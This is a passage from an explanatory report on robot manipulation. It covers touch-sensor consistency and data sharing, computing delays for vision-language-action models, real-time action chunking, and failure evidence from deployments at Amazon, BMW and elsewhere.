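| DIGIT | 58 seconds | 23% | 13% |

Replacing ReSkin's pad with a new one removed all the benefit of touch. AnySkin kept most of it because its magnetic particles are finer and more evenly magnetised, and its pad aligns itself. It did less well with USB plugs, where its success rate fell from 57% to 30%. The policy using DIGIT performed poorly even with the original pad, but images from two DIGIT sensors differed about as much as one sensor's image changed during the whole task. The researchers were testing their own invention and tried only one new pad per task, so the exact figures could easily change.

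If a replacement touch sensor gives different readings from the old one, the owner of a single robot has to spend a few hours recording new demonstrations. The problem is more serious for a company with a thousand robots, because it can't easily combine their recordings if the same squeeze produces different readings on each robot.

### Sharing data between sensors

The problem is worse between different kinds of sensor, because one produces an image, another a grid of pressures and a third a short list of forces. These differences have made it hard to share data or reuse models, according to Huxiu's *新一轮触觉热，真正值得关注的不只是硬件* (2026). In DoNews' *机器人补上“最后一厘米”，触觉的战争打响了* (2026), a Chinese industry report, the researcher Mu Yao says that several attempts to build touch datasets with other institutions left him heartbroken, and he turned to simulation instead.

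Touch datasets used to be very small. *Evaluating Tactile Foundation Models for End-to-End Imitation Learning in Contact-Rich Manipulation* (2026) describes Sparsh, a widely used model trained on about 460,000 touch images, or two to four hours of contact at 30 to 60 images a second. Some recent datasets are still small. *TacMind* (2026) pools 42 hours from three gel sensors, and some of its recordings lack usable data on how the robot moved.

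Researchers now have several ways to combine sensors. For *Heterogeneous Tactile Transformer*, Bi, Wang and colleagues (2026) recorded 1.6 million pairs of readings using four sensors. Their model has a separate input network for each sensor, and these feed into a shared network. It learns to fill in hidden parts of each reading and to represent paired readings in a similar way.

*FTP-1* (2026) presents a policy trained on about 3,000 hours of data from 26 sources, covering 21 kinds of touch sensor. The policy divides the hand into 24 regions, such as the tip of the thumb, and converts whatever a sensor measures there into a common format. It can also work with two sensors absent from the training data, but only after further training on them, so it doesn't yet make sensors interchangeable.

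Data from other sensors can help when a sensor has little data of its own. *Learning Heterogeneous Tactile Representation for General Dexterous Manipulation* (2026) compares a model trained on 228 hours of data from magnetic sensors with one that also received 772 hours from gel sensors and pressure grids. The additional data improved results even on a magnetic sensor that neither model had been trained on. More hours of data also improved a robot's performance, although the smallest model stopped improving at about 4,000 hours. A review, *Tactile-Guided Robot Learning* (2026), argues that variety in sensors, objects and forces matters as well as the number of samples.

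Robots may not need huge touch datasets. Yuan, Yi and colleagues started with a model trained on ordinary video and treated the gel sensor's images as another camera view. Their model averaged 83.4% on eight simulated tasks, compared with 84.5% for a rival model trained on more than 30,000 hours of robot data, most of which included touch. When trained on a fifth of that data, the rival model averaged 65.4%.

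Results varied widely around these averages. The rival did much better at inserting an object into a hole (99% against 67%) and plugging in an HDMI connector (68% against 45%), so extensive training with touch may matter most for tight fits. The video-based shortcut also depends on a sensor that produces images. It worked with two brands of gel sensor without retraining the part that processes the images, but a magnetic skin doesn't produce images.

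### T-Rex

Niu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *T-Rex*, tested how far a moderate amount of touch data can go. Their robot has two arms and two Sharpa Wave hands, whose fingertips measure both force and how the surface deforms. Training had three stages:

1. The model learned general hand movements from 22,889 hours of first-person video of people, without touch.
2. It learned from 100 hours of teleoperation with touch, covering more than 200 objects and 22 basic movements such as pressing, sliding and wiping.
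3. For each task, it learned from about 100 further demonstrations.

T-Rex refines each set of movements in ten steps. A slow network uses the camera images to do the first six steps once for every 16 actions. A fast network does the last four steps using the latest touch readings, and repeats them after every four actions. The robot can therefore correct its movements by touch without processing the images again. The fast network also receives each finger's last 16 force readings, so it can detect a change such as a sudden slip.

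T-Rex averaged 65% on 12 tasks, including transferring an egg, opening a lock and dealing cards. The best existing model managed 35%. These scores include partial credit, and each task had 16 attempts. On six of the tasks, Niu and colleagues removed one or both of the first two training stages:

| Human video | 100 hours with touch | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| No | No | 18% |
| No | Yes | 34% |
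| Yes | No | 45% |
| Yes | Yes | 65% |

Video without touch contributed more than the 100 hours of data with touch, which counts against Brooks's claim that companies are collecting the wrong data. But adding those 100 hours raised the score by 20 points, even though they amounted to less than half a percent of the video's length. Some of that gain came from learning to control the robot's arms and hands, but the touch readings themselves also mattered a great deal. Removing them in a separate test lowered the score from 65% to 42%.

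The design mattered too. When Niu and colleagues simply added force readings to an existing model, π0.5, its average fell from 17% to 6%.

### Touch in commercial hands

Some robot makers have already fitted touch sensors. Figure says its sensors can detect three grams, or about 0.03 newtons. That is close to the smallest force researchers measured with the most sensitive eFlesh (0.04 newtons) and far below AnySkin's 0.64 newtons. T-Rex shows that Sharpa's hands have touch sensors in every fingertip.

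Changingtek Robotics (2026) advertises a hand for recording demonstrations that measures forces up to 160 newtons with a precision of 0.1 newtons. It takes 30 readings a second and has 2.34 sensing points per square centimetre, about a hundredth of the density of nerve fibres in a fingertip. The company means it to match its grippers, so that robots can use the data.

*人形机器人开启“手足脑”极限挑战* (*Beijing Youth Daily*, 2026) describes touch as a new focus of competition and lists Xingdong Era and PaXini among the Chinese companies investing in it. Tashan Technology told DoNews that it ships tens of thousands of touch sensors a month. By May 2026, its orders for robot sensors were worth more than four times its 2025 revenue from that business. Volumes like these could create a mass market for touch sensors, though DoNews also reports that demand is growing faster than the technology.

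The smallest force a maker says its sensor can detect is a poor guide to whether the sensor is good enough for daily work. A fingertip that detects three grams when new might detect nothing under 30 grams after a month of handling boxes. Buyers would also need to know how much the readings drift, how long a pad lasts and whether a control policy still works after someone replaces the pad.

### The sensor or the use of its signal

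In the laboratory, touch sensors have improved faster than robots' ability to use them. Policies discard much of what the sensors already measure. Pattabiraman and colleagues recorded touch 100 times a second but gave their policy only ten readings a second. Yuan, Yi and colleagues' real robot used new touch readings only once a second, yet succeeded in 75% to 95% of attempts, depending on the task. A faster sensor alone would not have helped either robot.

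Better use of the same signal also improves performance. T-Rex scored 65% with its full design and 58% with a simpler way of reading force, using the same fingers. Tao and colleagues saw a larger gain when their robot inserted pegs. The sensors must already be supplying useful information for such gains to be possible.

Outside the laboratory, the sensor may be the slower part. Despite their success, Niu and colleagues say that distorted readings, drift between devices and the lack of dense sensing in the palm still hold back this kind of robot. Distortion and drift also make it harder to collect data for training models to use touch, so some apparent software problems start with inconsistent hardware. The lack of sensors in the palm is a simpler problem. People hold a hammer or a jar largely against the palm, so a robot with touch only in its fingertips gets no readings from most of that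 contact.

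## Whether computing is fast enough for real-time control

A touch sensor can register a slip within a few hundredths of a second, but the robot still has to compute a response. Moravec believed that computing power determined how fast robotics advanced. In the early 1970s he was writing programs that judged depth from pairs of images, and his mainframe was far too slow to run them in real time. His adviser, the AI pioneer John McCarthy, thought that existing computers were fast enough for human-level AI and that the field lacked ideas. McCarthy joked that it needed "2 Newtons and 3 Einsteins", according to Moravec's *Robot Predictions Evolution* (2004).

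### From the retina to the brain

Moravec (1998), in *Brains, Eyes and Computers*, estimated the whole brain's computing power by scaling up from the retina. He allowed 100 instructions for each of the retina's million detections, ten times a second, which makes 1,000 MIPS (millions of instructions per second). The brain has about 100,000 times the volume of the retina, so he multiplied by that ratio to get 100 million MIPS, or about 100 trillion instructions a second.

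That multiplication is the weakest step because it assumes that the rest of the brain does as much computing per cubic centimetre as the retina, and that programmers could imitate it just as efficiently. Moravec's estimate also rose from one trillion operations a second in 1974 to 10 trillion in the 1980s, when he scaled up from the retina by number of neurons, and then to 100 trillion when he scaled by volume instead.

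Many robots now carry an NVIDIA computer called Jetson Thor. *VLA-HWBench* (Xu, Tan and colleagues, 2026) gives its peak speed as 258 trillion floating-point operations a second with 16-bit numbers, where each operation is one addition or multiplication. That is 2.6 times the speed Moravec thought a brain needed. With more precise 32-bit numbers, Thor reaches 8.1 trillion, about a twelfth of his figure, and with less precise four-bit numbers it reaches about ten times his figure. Moravec counted instructions, which include fetching a number, comparing two numbers and jumping to another part of the program, as well as arithmetic. Thor's peak speed counts only arithmetic and assumes that the numbers are always ready.

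### What Moravec's forecasts got right

His hardware forecasts have held up well. In the 1990s he predicted that a $1,000 computer would reach 100 trillion operations a second by about 2030. The RTX 4090, a gaming graphics card, already peaks at 165 trillion with 16-bit numbers, though it costs more than $1,000. In 1998 he also expected large computers to do the training and robots to run copies of the result on modest processors, which is how companies now deploy robot policies.

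His earlier dates depended on funding that never came. In 1974 he thought a project on the scale of the Apollo programme could assemble enough computing power in about ten years.

His bigger mistake was to assume that human-level robots would arrive once computers were fast enough. Chips have passed his estimate of the computing required, but robots still struggle with plugs.

Moravec's estimate may have been too low, at least for current methods. The vision network in π0.5, a vision-language-action model from Physical Intelligence, does about 440 billion operations on two small images, or more than four million per pixel, while Moravec allowed 100 instructions per detection. Part of the gap arises because π0.5 has to recognise objects as well as find edges. Still, running its vision network on a million points ten times a second would take 44 trillion operations a second, almost half of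 what Moravec allowed for the whole brain.

McCarthy's position looks worse. π0.5 needs about 2.7 trillion operations to plan one action chunk. Until around 1990, AI researchers worked with computers that ran about one million instructions per second. At one operation per instruction, such a computer would have taken a month to plan one chunk. Faster computers were essential for today's methods, but researchers also had to invent those methods.

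### Arithmetic time and memory time

At Thor's peak 16-bit speed, those 2.7 trillion operations would take about 11 milliseconds. When Xu and colleagues ran the same job with ordinary software, it took 318 milliseconds.

Memory explains part of the gap. A model consists mostly of weights, the numbers it learned in training, and the chip has to fetch each weight from memory before multiplying by it. Thor can fetch 273 billion bytes a second, and it could do about 945 operations in the time it takes to fetch one byte.

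Moravec expected memory and speed to grow together, at about one megabyte for each MIPS. He estimated that a brain stores the equivalent of 100 million megabytes. Thor has 128 gigabytes of memory, about 780 times less, so a robot's computer that appears to match a brain's speed still has far less memory than he estimated for a brain.

Jiang and colleagues build both limits into their formula for latency. For each operation in the model, such as multiplying one layer's weights by its inputs:

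time = the larger of (arithmetic operations ÷ arithmetic speed) and (bytes moved ÷ memory speed)

The formula uses the larger of the two because a chip can fetch the next numbers while it calculates with the current ones. The computing time is the sum of the times for all the operations. If the model runs on another computer, each transfer adds the network's basic delay plus the number of bytes divided by the network's speed.

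Physical Intelligence's earlier model π0 makes a good example. It has about 2.7 billion weights, each taking two bytes in 16-bit form. Memory turns out to be the slower of the two for all three of its parts on Thor:

| Part of π0 | Size of weights | Times read per plan | Reading time | Full modelled time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vision encoder | 0.82 GB | 1 | 3.0 ms | 6.1 ms |
| Language model | 3.96 GB | 1 | 14.5 ms | 20.3 ms |
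| Action expert | 0.59 GB | 10 | 21.4 ms | 26.2 ms |
| Total | 5.37 GB | | 39 ms | 52.6 ms |

The action expert refines its movements in ten steps, and the chip has to read the expert's weights again for each step. So the expert accounts for more than half of the reading time, although it holds only about a ninth of the weights. The full modelled time, which also includes moving intermediate results in and out of memory, allows 19 plans a second.

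Doubling the memory speed would halve the 39 milliseconds needed to read the weights, but doubling the arithmetic speed would not reduce that time. NVIDIA's B100, whose memory is about 30 times as fast as Thor's, would finish the whole plan in 3.2 milliseconds by the same formula.

The formula gives a best-case running time. It predicts 30.4 milliseconds for π0 with three cameras on an RTX 4090, and a carefully tuned program took 36.8 milliseconds.

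Xu and colleagues also tested an AMD computer with less than a quarter of Thor's peak 16-bit speed but almost the same memory speed. Four of the 19 model versions they tried ran faster on the AMD machine. Its faster main processor may have helped too, but a chip's peak arithmetic speed is clearly a poor guide to how soon a robot gets its next plan.

### Measured delays on a robot's computer

The 19 versions came from 18 freely available models. On Thor, the fastest produced a plan in 77 milliseconds and the slowest took 6.3 seconds. The number of weights explained only 9% of the variation. NVIDIA's GR00T N1.7, with 3.1 billion weights, took 119 milliseconds. VLA-0 has only slightly more weights but took 53 times as long, because it writes out its movements as text, which requires running a language model 208 times. Two models that reason in words or images before they act took 2.4 and 4.5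 seconds.

π0.5 took 405 milliseconds, eight times what the formula gives for the fairly similar π0. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating VLA Inference with Perturbation Informed Execution*, ran π0.5 on the same chip in about 127 milliseconds.

The difference is mostly in software. The slower version kept part of the model, including the vision network, in 32-bit form, which Thor handles badly. It also processed three images although one was empty, and it sent the chip thousands of separate commands. Lee and colleagues used 16-bit numbers throughout, code tuned for the chip, and a recorded list of commands that the chip could replay. They also started timing after the images had reached the graphics processor, but this accounts for little of the difference, because preparing the images took only about 3 milliseconds in the slower version.

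When Xu and colleagues compiled π0.5, which means letting software reorganise the program for the chip, the gap nearly closed:

| How π0.5 ran on Thor | Time per plan |
|---|---|
| Ordinary software | 405 ms |
| Compiled | 157 ms |
| Tuned by Lee and colleagues | 127 ms |
| Tuned, with four-bit and eight-bit weights and a smaller job | 44 ms |

The smaller job in the last row, with two images and ten movements per plan, took 318 milliseconds with ordinary software, so better software and smaller weights made the model about seven times faster on the same chip. An owner who bought a faster computer to solve the original problem would have paid for speed that programmers could supply.

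These gains aren't yet widely available, because the fastest software supported only two of the 18 models. Compiling π0.5 could also change the movements it produced, and sometimes reversed a command to the gripper. Xu and colleagues checked how closely the movements produced with smaller weights matched the originals, but they didn't test whether a robot using those weights still succeeded at its task.

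Some of the remaining delay has mundane causes. After tuning, GR00T N1.7 still spent 39% of its time preparing images and text on the main processor. A third of that time went to waking parts of the processor that had gone idle while the graphics chip was working.

Xu and colleagues count a model as fast enough if it can produce 20 movements a second, the rate at which their simulated robot uses them. Ten of the 19 versions passed. π0.5 passed easily because it plans 50 movements at a time, but by the time the robot makes the last one, the images used for the plan are almost three seconds old.

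### How far things move in the meantime

Suppose a robot's hand is moving at half a metre a second, an unhurried reach for a person. The table shows how far it travels during three of the measured delays, and how far a dropped object would fall:

| Delay | Hand at 0.5 m/s | Object in free fall |
|---|---|---|
| 44 ms | 2.2 cm | 1 cm |
| 127 ms | 6.4 cm | 8 cm |
| 405 ms | 20 cm | 80 cm |

Delay does harm when something happens that the robot's plan didn't allow for. Otherwise, the distance the hand covers during the delay matters less, because the robot planned that movement and a mug on a table will still be where the camera saw it. Robots can also slow down before they touch anything. At 2 centimetres a second, the hand covers only 2.5 millimetres in 127 milliseconds.

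A robot that checks its surroundings more often should cope better with surprises. Lee and colleagues tested this on a real arm, which tried to hang up a roll of tape, press a stapler and stack two cubes, with 36 attempts at each task. The policy planned 16 movements at a time, at 30 movements a second, and the team varied how many the arm made before planning again. The last column multiplies the number of plans by the time Thor takes to make each one.

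| Movements before the next plan | Time covered | Success | Computing time per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.13 s | 77.8% | 56 s |
| 8 | 0.27 s | 90.7% | 22 s |
| 12 | 0.40 s | 86.1% | 13 s |
| 16 | 0.53 s | 76.9% | 10 s |

The robot succeeded less often when it looked either too rarely or too often. Each plan starts from new random numbers, so frequent planning probably gave the robot more chances to switch between two good ways of doing the task and complete neither. If so, using a faster computer only to make this robot plan more often would have lowered its success rate.

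Lee and colleagues' own method adjusts the interval between plans. The model makes three candidate plans, then makes a second version of each using slightly different random numbers. When the two versions start to disagree, the software treats the plan as unreliable from that point. With this method, the arm followed its plan for longer while carrying a cube and planned again sooner near a grasp. It succeeded in 93.5% of attempts and made a third fewer plans than with the best fixed interval. The gain in success was three attempts out of 108, which could easily be luck, but the saving in computing is clear.

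### Real-time chunking

Physical Intelligence's early robots paused after each chunk of movements while the model computed the next. The company's *Real-Time Action Chunking with Large Models* (2025) explains that these pauses wasted time and also disrupted the models' performance, because the human demonstrations contained none.

One remedy is to compute the next chunk while the arm is still moving, but the new chunk may not continue smoothly from the old one. Suppose the old plan moves the hand over an obstacle and the new plan moves it underneath. Switching halfway jerks the arm, and averaging the two plans sends the hand into the obstacle.

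Black, Galliker and Levine (2025), in *Real-Time Execution of Action Chunking Flow Policies*, solve this with a method they call real-time chunking. With π0.5, which plans 50 movements of 20 milliseconds each, it works like this:

1. When the arm has made the first 25 movements of its current chunk, the robot takes new images and starts computing the next chunk. The arm keeps moving.
2. The software assumes that the computation will take as long as the slowest recent one, for example six movements, or 120 milliseconds.
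3. The arm will have made those six movements before the new chunk is ready, so the software fixes them as the start of the new chunk.
4. Another 19 movements of the old chunk overlap with the new one. The software pulls the new chunk towards them, strongly at first and then less and less. If a fixed movement has a weight of 1, the next one has a weight of 0.88, and the last of the 19 has almost none. The model can still change course if the new images call for it.
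5. The model fills in the final 25 movements freely.
6. When the new chunk is ready, the arm continues from its seventh movement.

The idea comes from programs that fill in a missing part of a photograph so that it matches the rest. At each refinement step, the software estimates what the finished chunk will look like, compares it with the old movements and nudges it towards them. This raised the model's computing time from 76 to 97 milliseconds.

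Black and colleagues tested the method on a two-armed robot with six tasks: lighting a candle with a match, plugging in both ends of an Ethernet cable, making a bed, folding a shirt, folding crumpled laundry and putting dishes in a sink. The usual delay was about 120 milliseconds. They also tested added delays of 100 and 200 milliseconds, the larger of which took the total above 300, and ran each task ten times at each setting.

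With real-time chunking, the robot worked equally fast at every delay, while the robot that paused became steadily slower as the delay grew. With any added delay, averaging the chunks shook the arms hard enough to trigger the robot's safety stop.

The smoother robot also made fewer mistakes. It progressed faster than the pausing robot even after the team subtracted the pauses. Its final score was much higher on the match task, which had taken a woman with numbed fingertips four times as long as usual. The robot had no second try at that task, so a mistake lowered the score more.

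This experiment is close to a direct test of whether computing speed limits what the robot can do. When the team slowed the computer, the robot with good software still got as much done, so a faster computer probably would not have helped much with these six tasks. Computing speed did matter for the robot that paused.

Black, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Training-Time Action Conditioning for Efficient Real-Time Chunking*, later removed the extra work by training the model to continue a chunk from its first few movements, so the software no longer had to steer it. This cut the total delay from 135 to 108 milliseconds. The robot made espresso and built boxes about as well and as fast as with the first method, and in simulation the new version performed better under long delays.

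### Catching and slipping

Real-time chunking removes the pause but doesn't make the robot notice things sooner. If a cup starts to slip just after the robot has taken its images, then with the settings above, the robot takes the next images half a second later and needs another 120 milliseconds to act on them. A dropped cup falls 1.9 metres in those 0.62 seconds. This weakness is hard to see in the six tasks because laundry, cables and dishes stay where they are, and the robot could usually try again.

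Taking images more often seems to be worthwhile for fast tasks. Black, Galliker and Levine also ran 12 simulated tasks with a lot of throwing, catching and balancing, in which random errors disturbed every movement. With real-time chunking, success rose each time they shortened the interval between observations, whereas Lee and colleagues' arm did worse at its shortest interval. Slow reactions did more harm in the simulated tasks, and the software kept successive plans consistent. Either difference could explain the contrasting results.

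They didn't test catching on a real robot. An egg thrown from 0.9 metres, as in Holson's second challenge, can arrive in 0.3 seconds. If a camera takes 33 milliseconds to deliver an image and the model takes 127, the hand has about 140 milliseconds to move, enough to travel 10 centimetres at an average of 0.7 metres a second. The robot could catch the egg only if it was looking at the right moment and predicted the egg's path correctly from very few images.

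Stopping a slip is easier to speed up because the robot only has to squeeze harder, which doesn't require understanding the scene. People tighten their grip within 60 to 80 milliseconds. A large model that takes 127 milliseconds would often be too late, since an object in free fall would already have dropped 8 centimetres and left the fingers. The small network that Ji and colleagues used to correct movements by touch needs about 3 milliseconds and runs 30 times a second, so it would respond within about 36 milliseconds of a slip reaching the sensor. A falling object drops less than a centimetre in that time. The motors then need time to close the fingers.

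Networks of that size put little load on a computer like Thor. If a robot with such a loop still drops things, the cause is more likely to be a sensor that missed the slip, a weak finger or a shortage of training examples.

Splitting a large model into fast and slow parts helps less. Jiang and colleagues calculated that if π0 ran its language model only five times a second and its vision encoder and action expert as often as possible, the rate of new movements on Thor would rise from 19 to 28 a second. The action expert would still have to read its weights ten times for each plan. The touch network is much quicker because it skips the images and the large model.

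### Onboard or in the cloud

A robot can also send its images to a faster computer elsewhere. Jiang and colleagues calculated the total delay for π0 in several arrangements:

| Where π0 runs | Connection | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Thor, on the robot | None | 53 ms |
| B100, nearby | WiFi 7 | 8 ms |
| B100, nearby | 5G | 28 ms |
| B100, nearby | 4G | 73 ms |
| B100, in a well-connected data centre | Wired | 23 ms |
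| B100, in a distant data centre | 4G | 273 ms |

The remote computer is faster than the robot's onboard computer, Thor, unless the connection is poor. Even an RTX 4090 reached over WiFi would be faster than Thor. Dividing the model between the onboard and remote computers is usually the worst choice, because the server has to send the language model's intermediate results to the robot. Over 5G, that transfer alone would take 258 milliseconds.

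Measurements on real robots are fairly consistent with this. Physical Intelligence ran the models for its real-time chunking tests on a separate workstation. For the mobile robot, the total delay was 139 milliseconds, of which communication over the network took only 21. But that robot was connected to the network by cable, and a robot walking around a house wouldn't be.

Jiang and colleagues' table assumes a steady connection, but a wireless connection can drop out. A robot with a one-second chunk of actions can then continue for at most a second before it has to stop or fall back on something simpler. Stopping is safe when the robot is folding a shirt, but a humanoid about to fall can't wait for the connection to return, so the fast control loops for balance and grip have to run on the robot. Some owners will also object to sending pictures of their homes to a distant server.

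A robot can partly make up for a slow network by sending new images before the last plan has come back. In the worst case in the table, this raises the rate from about 4 plans a second to 50. But each plan is still based on images 273 milliseconds old, so the robot doesn't react any sooner.

A slow robot can get by with very little computing where little changes around it, which helps on the Moon, where there is no nearby data centre. In *End-to-End Vision-Language-Action Policies for Autonomous Lunar Rover Docking*, Huang and Gao (2026) trained a simulated rover to predict how far it could safely drive before it had to run its model again, with a minimum of 2 metres. At the rover's top speed of 0.8 metres a second, this gives the computer at least 2.5 seconds between most plans.

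### Whether onboard computing caps the size of a model

Physical Intelligence expects the best robot models to keep growing, and doesn't want to restrict itself to those that fit on a mobile robot. Jiang and colleagues calculated what Thor could do with larger versions of π0:

| Weights | Plans a second on Thor | Plans a second on a B100 |
|---|---|---|
| 2.7 billion | 19 | 314 |
| 9.1 billion | 3.9 | 74 |
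| 16.7 billion | 2.1 | 40 |
| 81.3 billion | Too large for its memory | 9.6 |

If a robot has to make ten plans a second, Thor can run a model of up to about five billion weights in 16-bit form. A larger model may still be usable, because real-time chunking worked well with delays of more than 300 milliseconds, and a model with 9.1 billion weights would have a delay of about 260. For tasks such as handling laundry or cables, Thor might therefore run a model three times the size of π0 if its software came close to the ideal speed.

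Storing each weight in four bits would shrink the 81-billion-parameter model to about 41 gigabytes, which would fit in Thor's memory. Reading the weights for one plan would still take about a third of a second at best, because the action expert grows with the rest of the model.

A smaller model can sometimes match a larger one and run faster. *TurboVLA* (Xie, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes a policy with 0.2 billion weights and no large language model. On LIBERO, a widely used set of simulated tasks, the policy succeeded in 97.6% of attempts, effectively tying with the larger π0.5 at 96.9%. On the same RTX 4090, it took 31 milliseconds per plan, compared with 239 for π0.5. Xie and colleagues argue that once an instruction names the skill, the policy only has to find the right objects and move, so it doesn't need a large model's general knowledge.

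They are probably right about tasks like those in LIBERO, where a policy trains on the same tasks it later performs. The result is much weaker evidence about unfamiliar tasks, which are why developers added language models. Many models also now get almost the maximum score on this test, so it can't show what a larger model might add.

Much of what a large model adds is help that a robot doesn't need immediately. A robot that drops a plate has several seconds to work out that the plate needs another wash, so it can use a model in a data centre. The limit on onboard models matters most when a robot has to understand something new and react at once, for example when a child reaches for a hot pan. The robot then needs either a large model with a very short delay or a small one that has already learned what to do.

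## What working robots and forecasts show about delay

About five million robots now work in factories, according to Euronews' *Five million robots now work in factories as humanoid hype is tested* (2026), but robots that choose how to grasp and place each object are still rare. The daily work of such robots is the best evidence of what holds robots back outside the laboratory, but companies seldom publish what goes wrong, though Amazon has.

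### 100,000 attempts to fill a shelf

Amazon keeps stock in fabric shelving units divided into bins, with elastic bands across the front to stop items falling out. *Stow* (2025) describes a robot that fills these bins. One device parts the bands, and an arm pushes a new item into the bin. If there is no free space, the arm first slides in a thin metal plank and sweeps the other items to one side. The robot uses cameras to estimate how much room the bin has, and force sensors on the arm help measure how much room the sweep makes.

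People checked the result of 100,000 attempts in a working warehouse:

| | All attempts | Into free space | After sweeping items aside |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of attempts | 100% | 80% | 20% |
| Item stowed correctly | 85.9% | 90.7% | 66.7% |
| Item not stowed, but still in the gripper | 9.3% | 5.7% | 23.7% |
| Item dropped or damaged, or another defect | 4.8% | 3.6% | 9.7% |

The robot did much worse in bins where it had to push against other items. Those bins were also fuller, so the extra contact may not explain the whole difference.

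When an item stays in the gripper, the robot loses only time because it can try again later, but a defect usually requires a person to step in. In March 2025 the robots stowed 224 items an hour, compared with 243 for people on the same floor. At that pace, each robot would cause 12 or 13 defects an hour. *Stow* therefore ranks reducing defects above increasing speed as a condition for using many more of these robots.

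The paper describes the main causes but doesn't give a complete count. They can be sorted roughly as follows:

| Kind of failure | What happened |
|---|---|
| Missed contact | Soft or very thin items pushed back too weakly for the robot to notice that they had caught on the bin or stayed in the gripper |
| Hardware | The device for parting the bands failed to clear them in 4.8% of attempts, which caused 19% of the drops |
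| Slow reaction | Not among the main causes |
| Poor judgement | The robot gripped light boxes as hard as heavy ones, with 80 newtons, which caused 10% of the damage |

Force sensing already prevents some defects. If the sensors show that the plank hasn't made enough room, the robot keeps hold of the item. Without that check, some attempts that only wasted time would have ended with an item on the floor. The sensors also correct the cameras' estimates of free space, which were 36 millimetres too low on average. Once the robot had touched a bin, the average error almost disappeared, although individual estimates still varied widely.

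Better touch sensing might not be the best way to fix the remaining missed contacts. In one case, a soft toy in a plastic bag caught on the edge of the bin, bent downwards and fell, and the force readings didn't reveal the problem. The paper suggests using a camera to watch the item as it goes in.

How much the software had learned also limited the robot's speed. In a separate test on the same hardware, software that had learned which attempts were likely to succeed raised the rate from 308 to 326 items an hour.

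People are still faster at rearranging a bin. Amazon's robot nearly keeps up because it has a separate device for each part of the job, so one can pick up an item while another parts the bands. Amazon worked around the shortage of dexterous robot hands by building a machine for one job, but that approach wouldn't work for a robot meant to do every job.

### Robots with remote helpers

In Physical Intelligence's *The Physical Intelligence Layer* (2026), two companies that use its models report their own results. Ultra's robots pack orders in warehouses, and one worked a full shift at 96.4% autonomy. Weave's robots fold clothes in a San Francisco laundromat. When Physical Intelligence added Weave's data to the model's early training, the robots missed two or more grasps in a row 42% less often, and remote staff intervened half as often.

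More training data reduced Weave's missed grasps, which suggests that too little training data caused many of them. The result doesn't show whether touch sensors would have reduced them further. Neither company breaks down the causes of the remaining interventions, so it's unclear how many came from missed contact, broken parts, slow reactions or poor judgement.

If Ultra measures autonomy as a share of time, as Weave does, its robot needed about 17 minutes of help per eight hours. One person could then look after at most 27 robots, provided that no two ever needed help at once. However, a single event can make many machines need help at the same time. *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* (Brooks, 2026) reports that Waymo's driverless taxis met thousands of dark traffic lights during a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025. The taxis sent remote staff so many requests for confirmation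 that a backlog formed and stationary cars blocked junctions. A new type of packaging could similarly leave many robots in a warehouse needing help at once.

*Where Autonomy Works* (Rivière and Denain, 2026), a review of 14 tasks from the research organisation Epoch AI, concludes that the main bottleneck is transfer, the ability to cope with new objects and places without extensive retraining. DYNA's robots folded more than 200,000 towels for ten commercial clients in three months, with a 99% acceptance rate, but towels are simple and uniform. The Chinese battery maker CATL claims that its humanoids plug flexible cables into battery packs at human speed with 99% reliability. A factory can supply the same cable all day, but at the Beijing Games a cable softer than the one used in training caused trouble.

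Rivière and Denain also put the reliability of warehouse robots such as Amazon's at over 99%, based on interviews with roboticists. *Stow* reports much lower reliability. Even if retries don't count as failures, 4.8% of attempts ended in a defect. The robots may have improved since 2025, or the roboticists may have had easier jobs in mind, but the difference is a reason to prefer failure counts to estimates.

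According to the review, speed is less important because a robot can work 20 hours a day, and typical robots are 3 to 10 times slower than people. That reasoning holds up for the fastest of these robots, which would do nearly seven hours' worth of human work in a day, but the slowest would do only two.

Much of the difficulty of transfer is a software problem, but a controlled workplace also demands less of a robot's hardware. A robot on a production line doesn't have to feel for a part at the bottom of a bag if someone has designed a rack that holds it in plain view. So if robots succeed in controlled places and fail elsewhere, that alone can't show whether they need better learning, touch or hands.

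### Humanoids in factories and homes

The longest humanoid deployment with published figures is at BMW's plant in Spartanburg, South Carolina. Figure's *F.02 Contributed to the Production of 30,000 Cars at BMW* reports that its Figure 02 robot ran for more than 1,250 hours and loaded over 90,000 sheet-metal parts onto a welding fixture. The robot had to place each part to within 5 millimetres.

The robot loaded three parts per cycle, so it completed about 30,000 cycles, or one every two and a half minutes. The target was 84 seconds. The robot may have spent some of the extra time waiting for the rest of the line, but people in car plants are still faster than humanoids, according to Carscoops' *Walking, Talking Factory Robots Are Here, But Humans Are Still Faster* (2026).

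Figure also aimed for more than 99% correct loads per shift and no human interventions. Assembly Magazine says the company didn't share how well the robots met these goals. At the average pace, a ten-hour shift has about 240 cycles, so a robot that got 99% of them right would make two or three bad loads. To avoid interventions, it would have to be more accurate than that or correct its own mistakes.

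Figure says the forearm failed most often. It had to fit a wrist with three degrees of freedom into a small space without overheating. For its next model, Figure 03, the company removed a circuit board and the moving cables from the wrist, much as Boston Dynamics kept cables out of its new hand's joints. Figure doesn't report the number of hardware failures or sort the robot's other errors by type, so readers can't tell whether hardware stopped the robot more often than missed contact or poor judgement did.

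Figure 03 was the first Figure robot with fingertip touch sensors and palm cameras, so the earlier robot's work at BMW is good evidence that a humanoid can load sheet metal without either. It is not known whether the sensors and cameras would have made that robot more accurate.

Simpler machines have lasted far longer. Brooks's former company, Rethink Robotics, made a one-armed factory robot called Sawyer. Brooks reports that one in Oregon had run for 35,236 hours when its owner shut it down in late 2025, which is 28 times Figure's total at BMW.

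Homes are harder for robots than factories. In September 2026, Figure tested its Helix 2.5 model in 30 homes that were new to the robots, where they had to tidy living rooms, fold towels and make beds. *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* (Salvador, 2026) reports that they completed the whole task in 56% of trials, while a model trained without Figure's data on human behaviour succeeded in 9%. These are Figure's own numbers, but the large gap came from a change in training data, so learning clearly limited performance on these chores. The failures in the other 44% of trials could have any mixture of causes.

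### Ten steps at 99%

A success rate that looks excellent in a demonstration can be too low for everyday work. Suppose packing an order takes ten steps, and a robot gets each one right 99% of the time. If the steps fail independently, the robot packs the whole order correctly about 90% of the time (0.99<sup>10</sup>).

Now suppose a touch sensor lets the robot notice most bad grasps in time to correct them, so it fails at one step in 1,000 instead of one in 100. Both figures are invented.

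| | Without the sensor | With the sensor |
|---|---|---|
| Success at each step | 99% | 99.9% |
| Success at the whole order | 90% | 99% |
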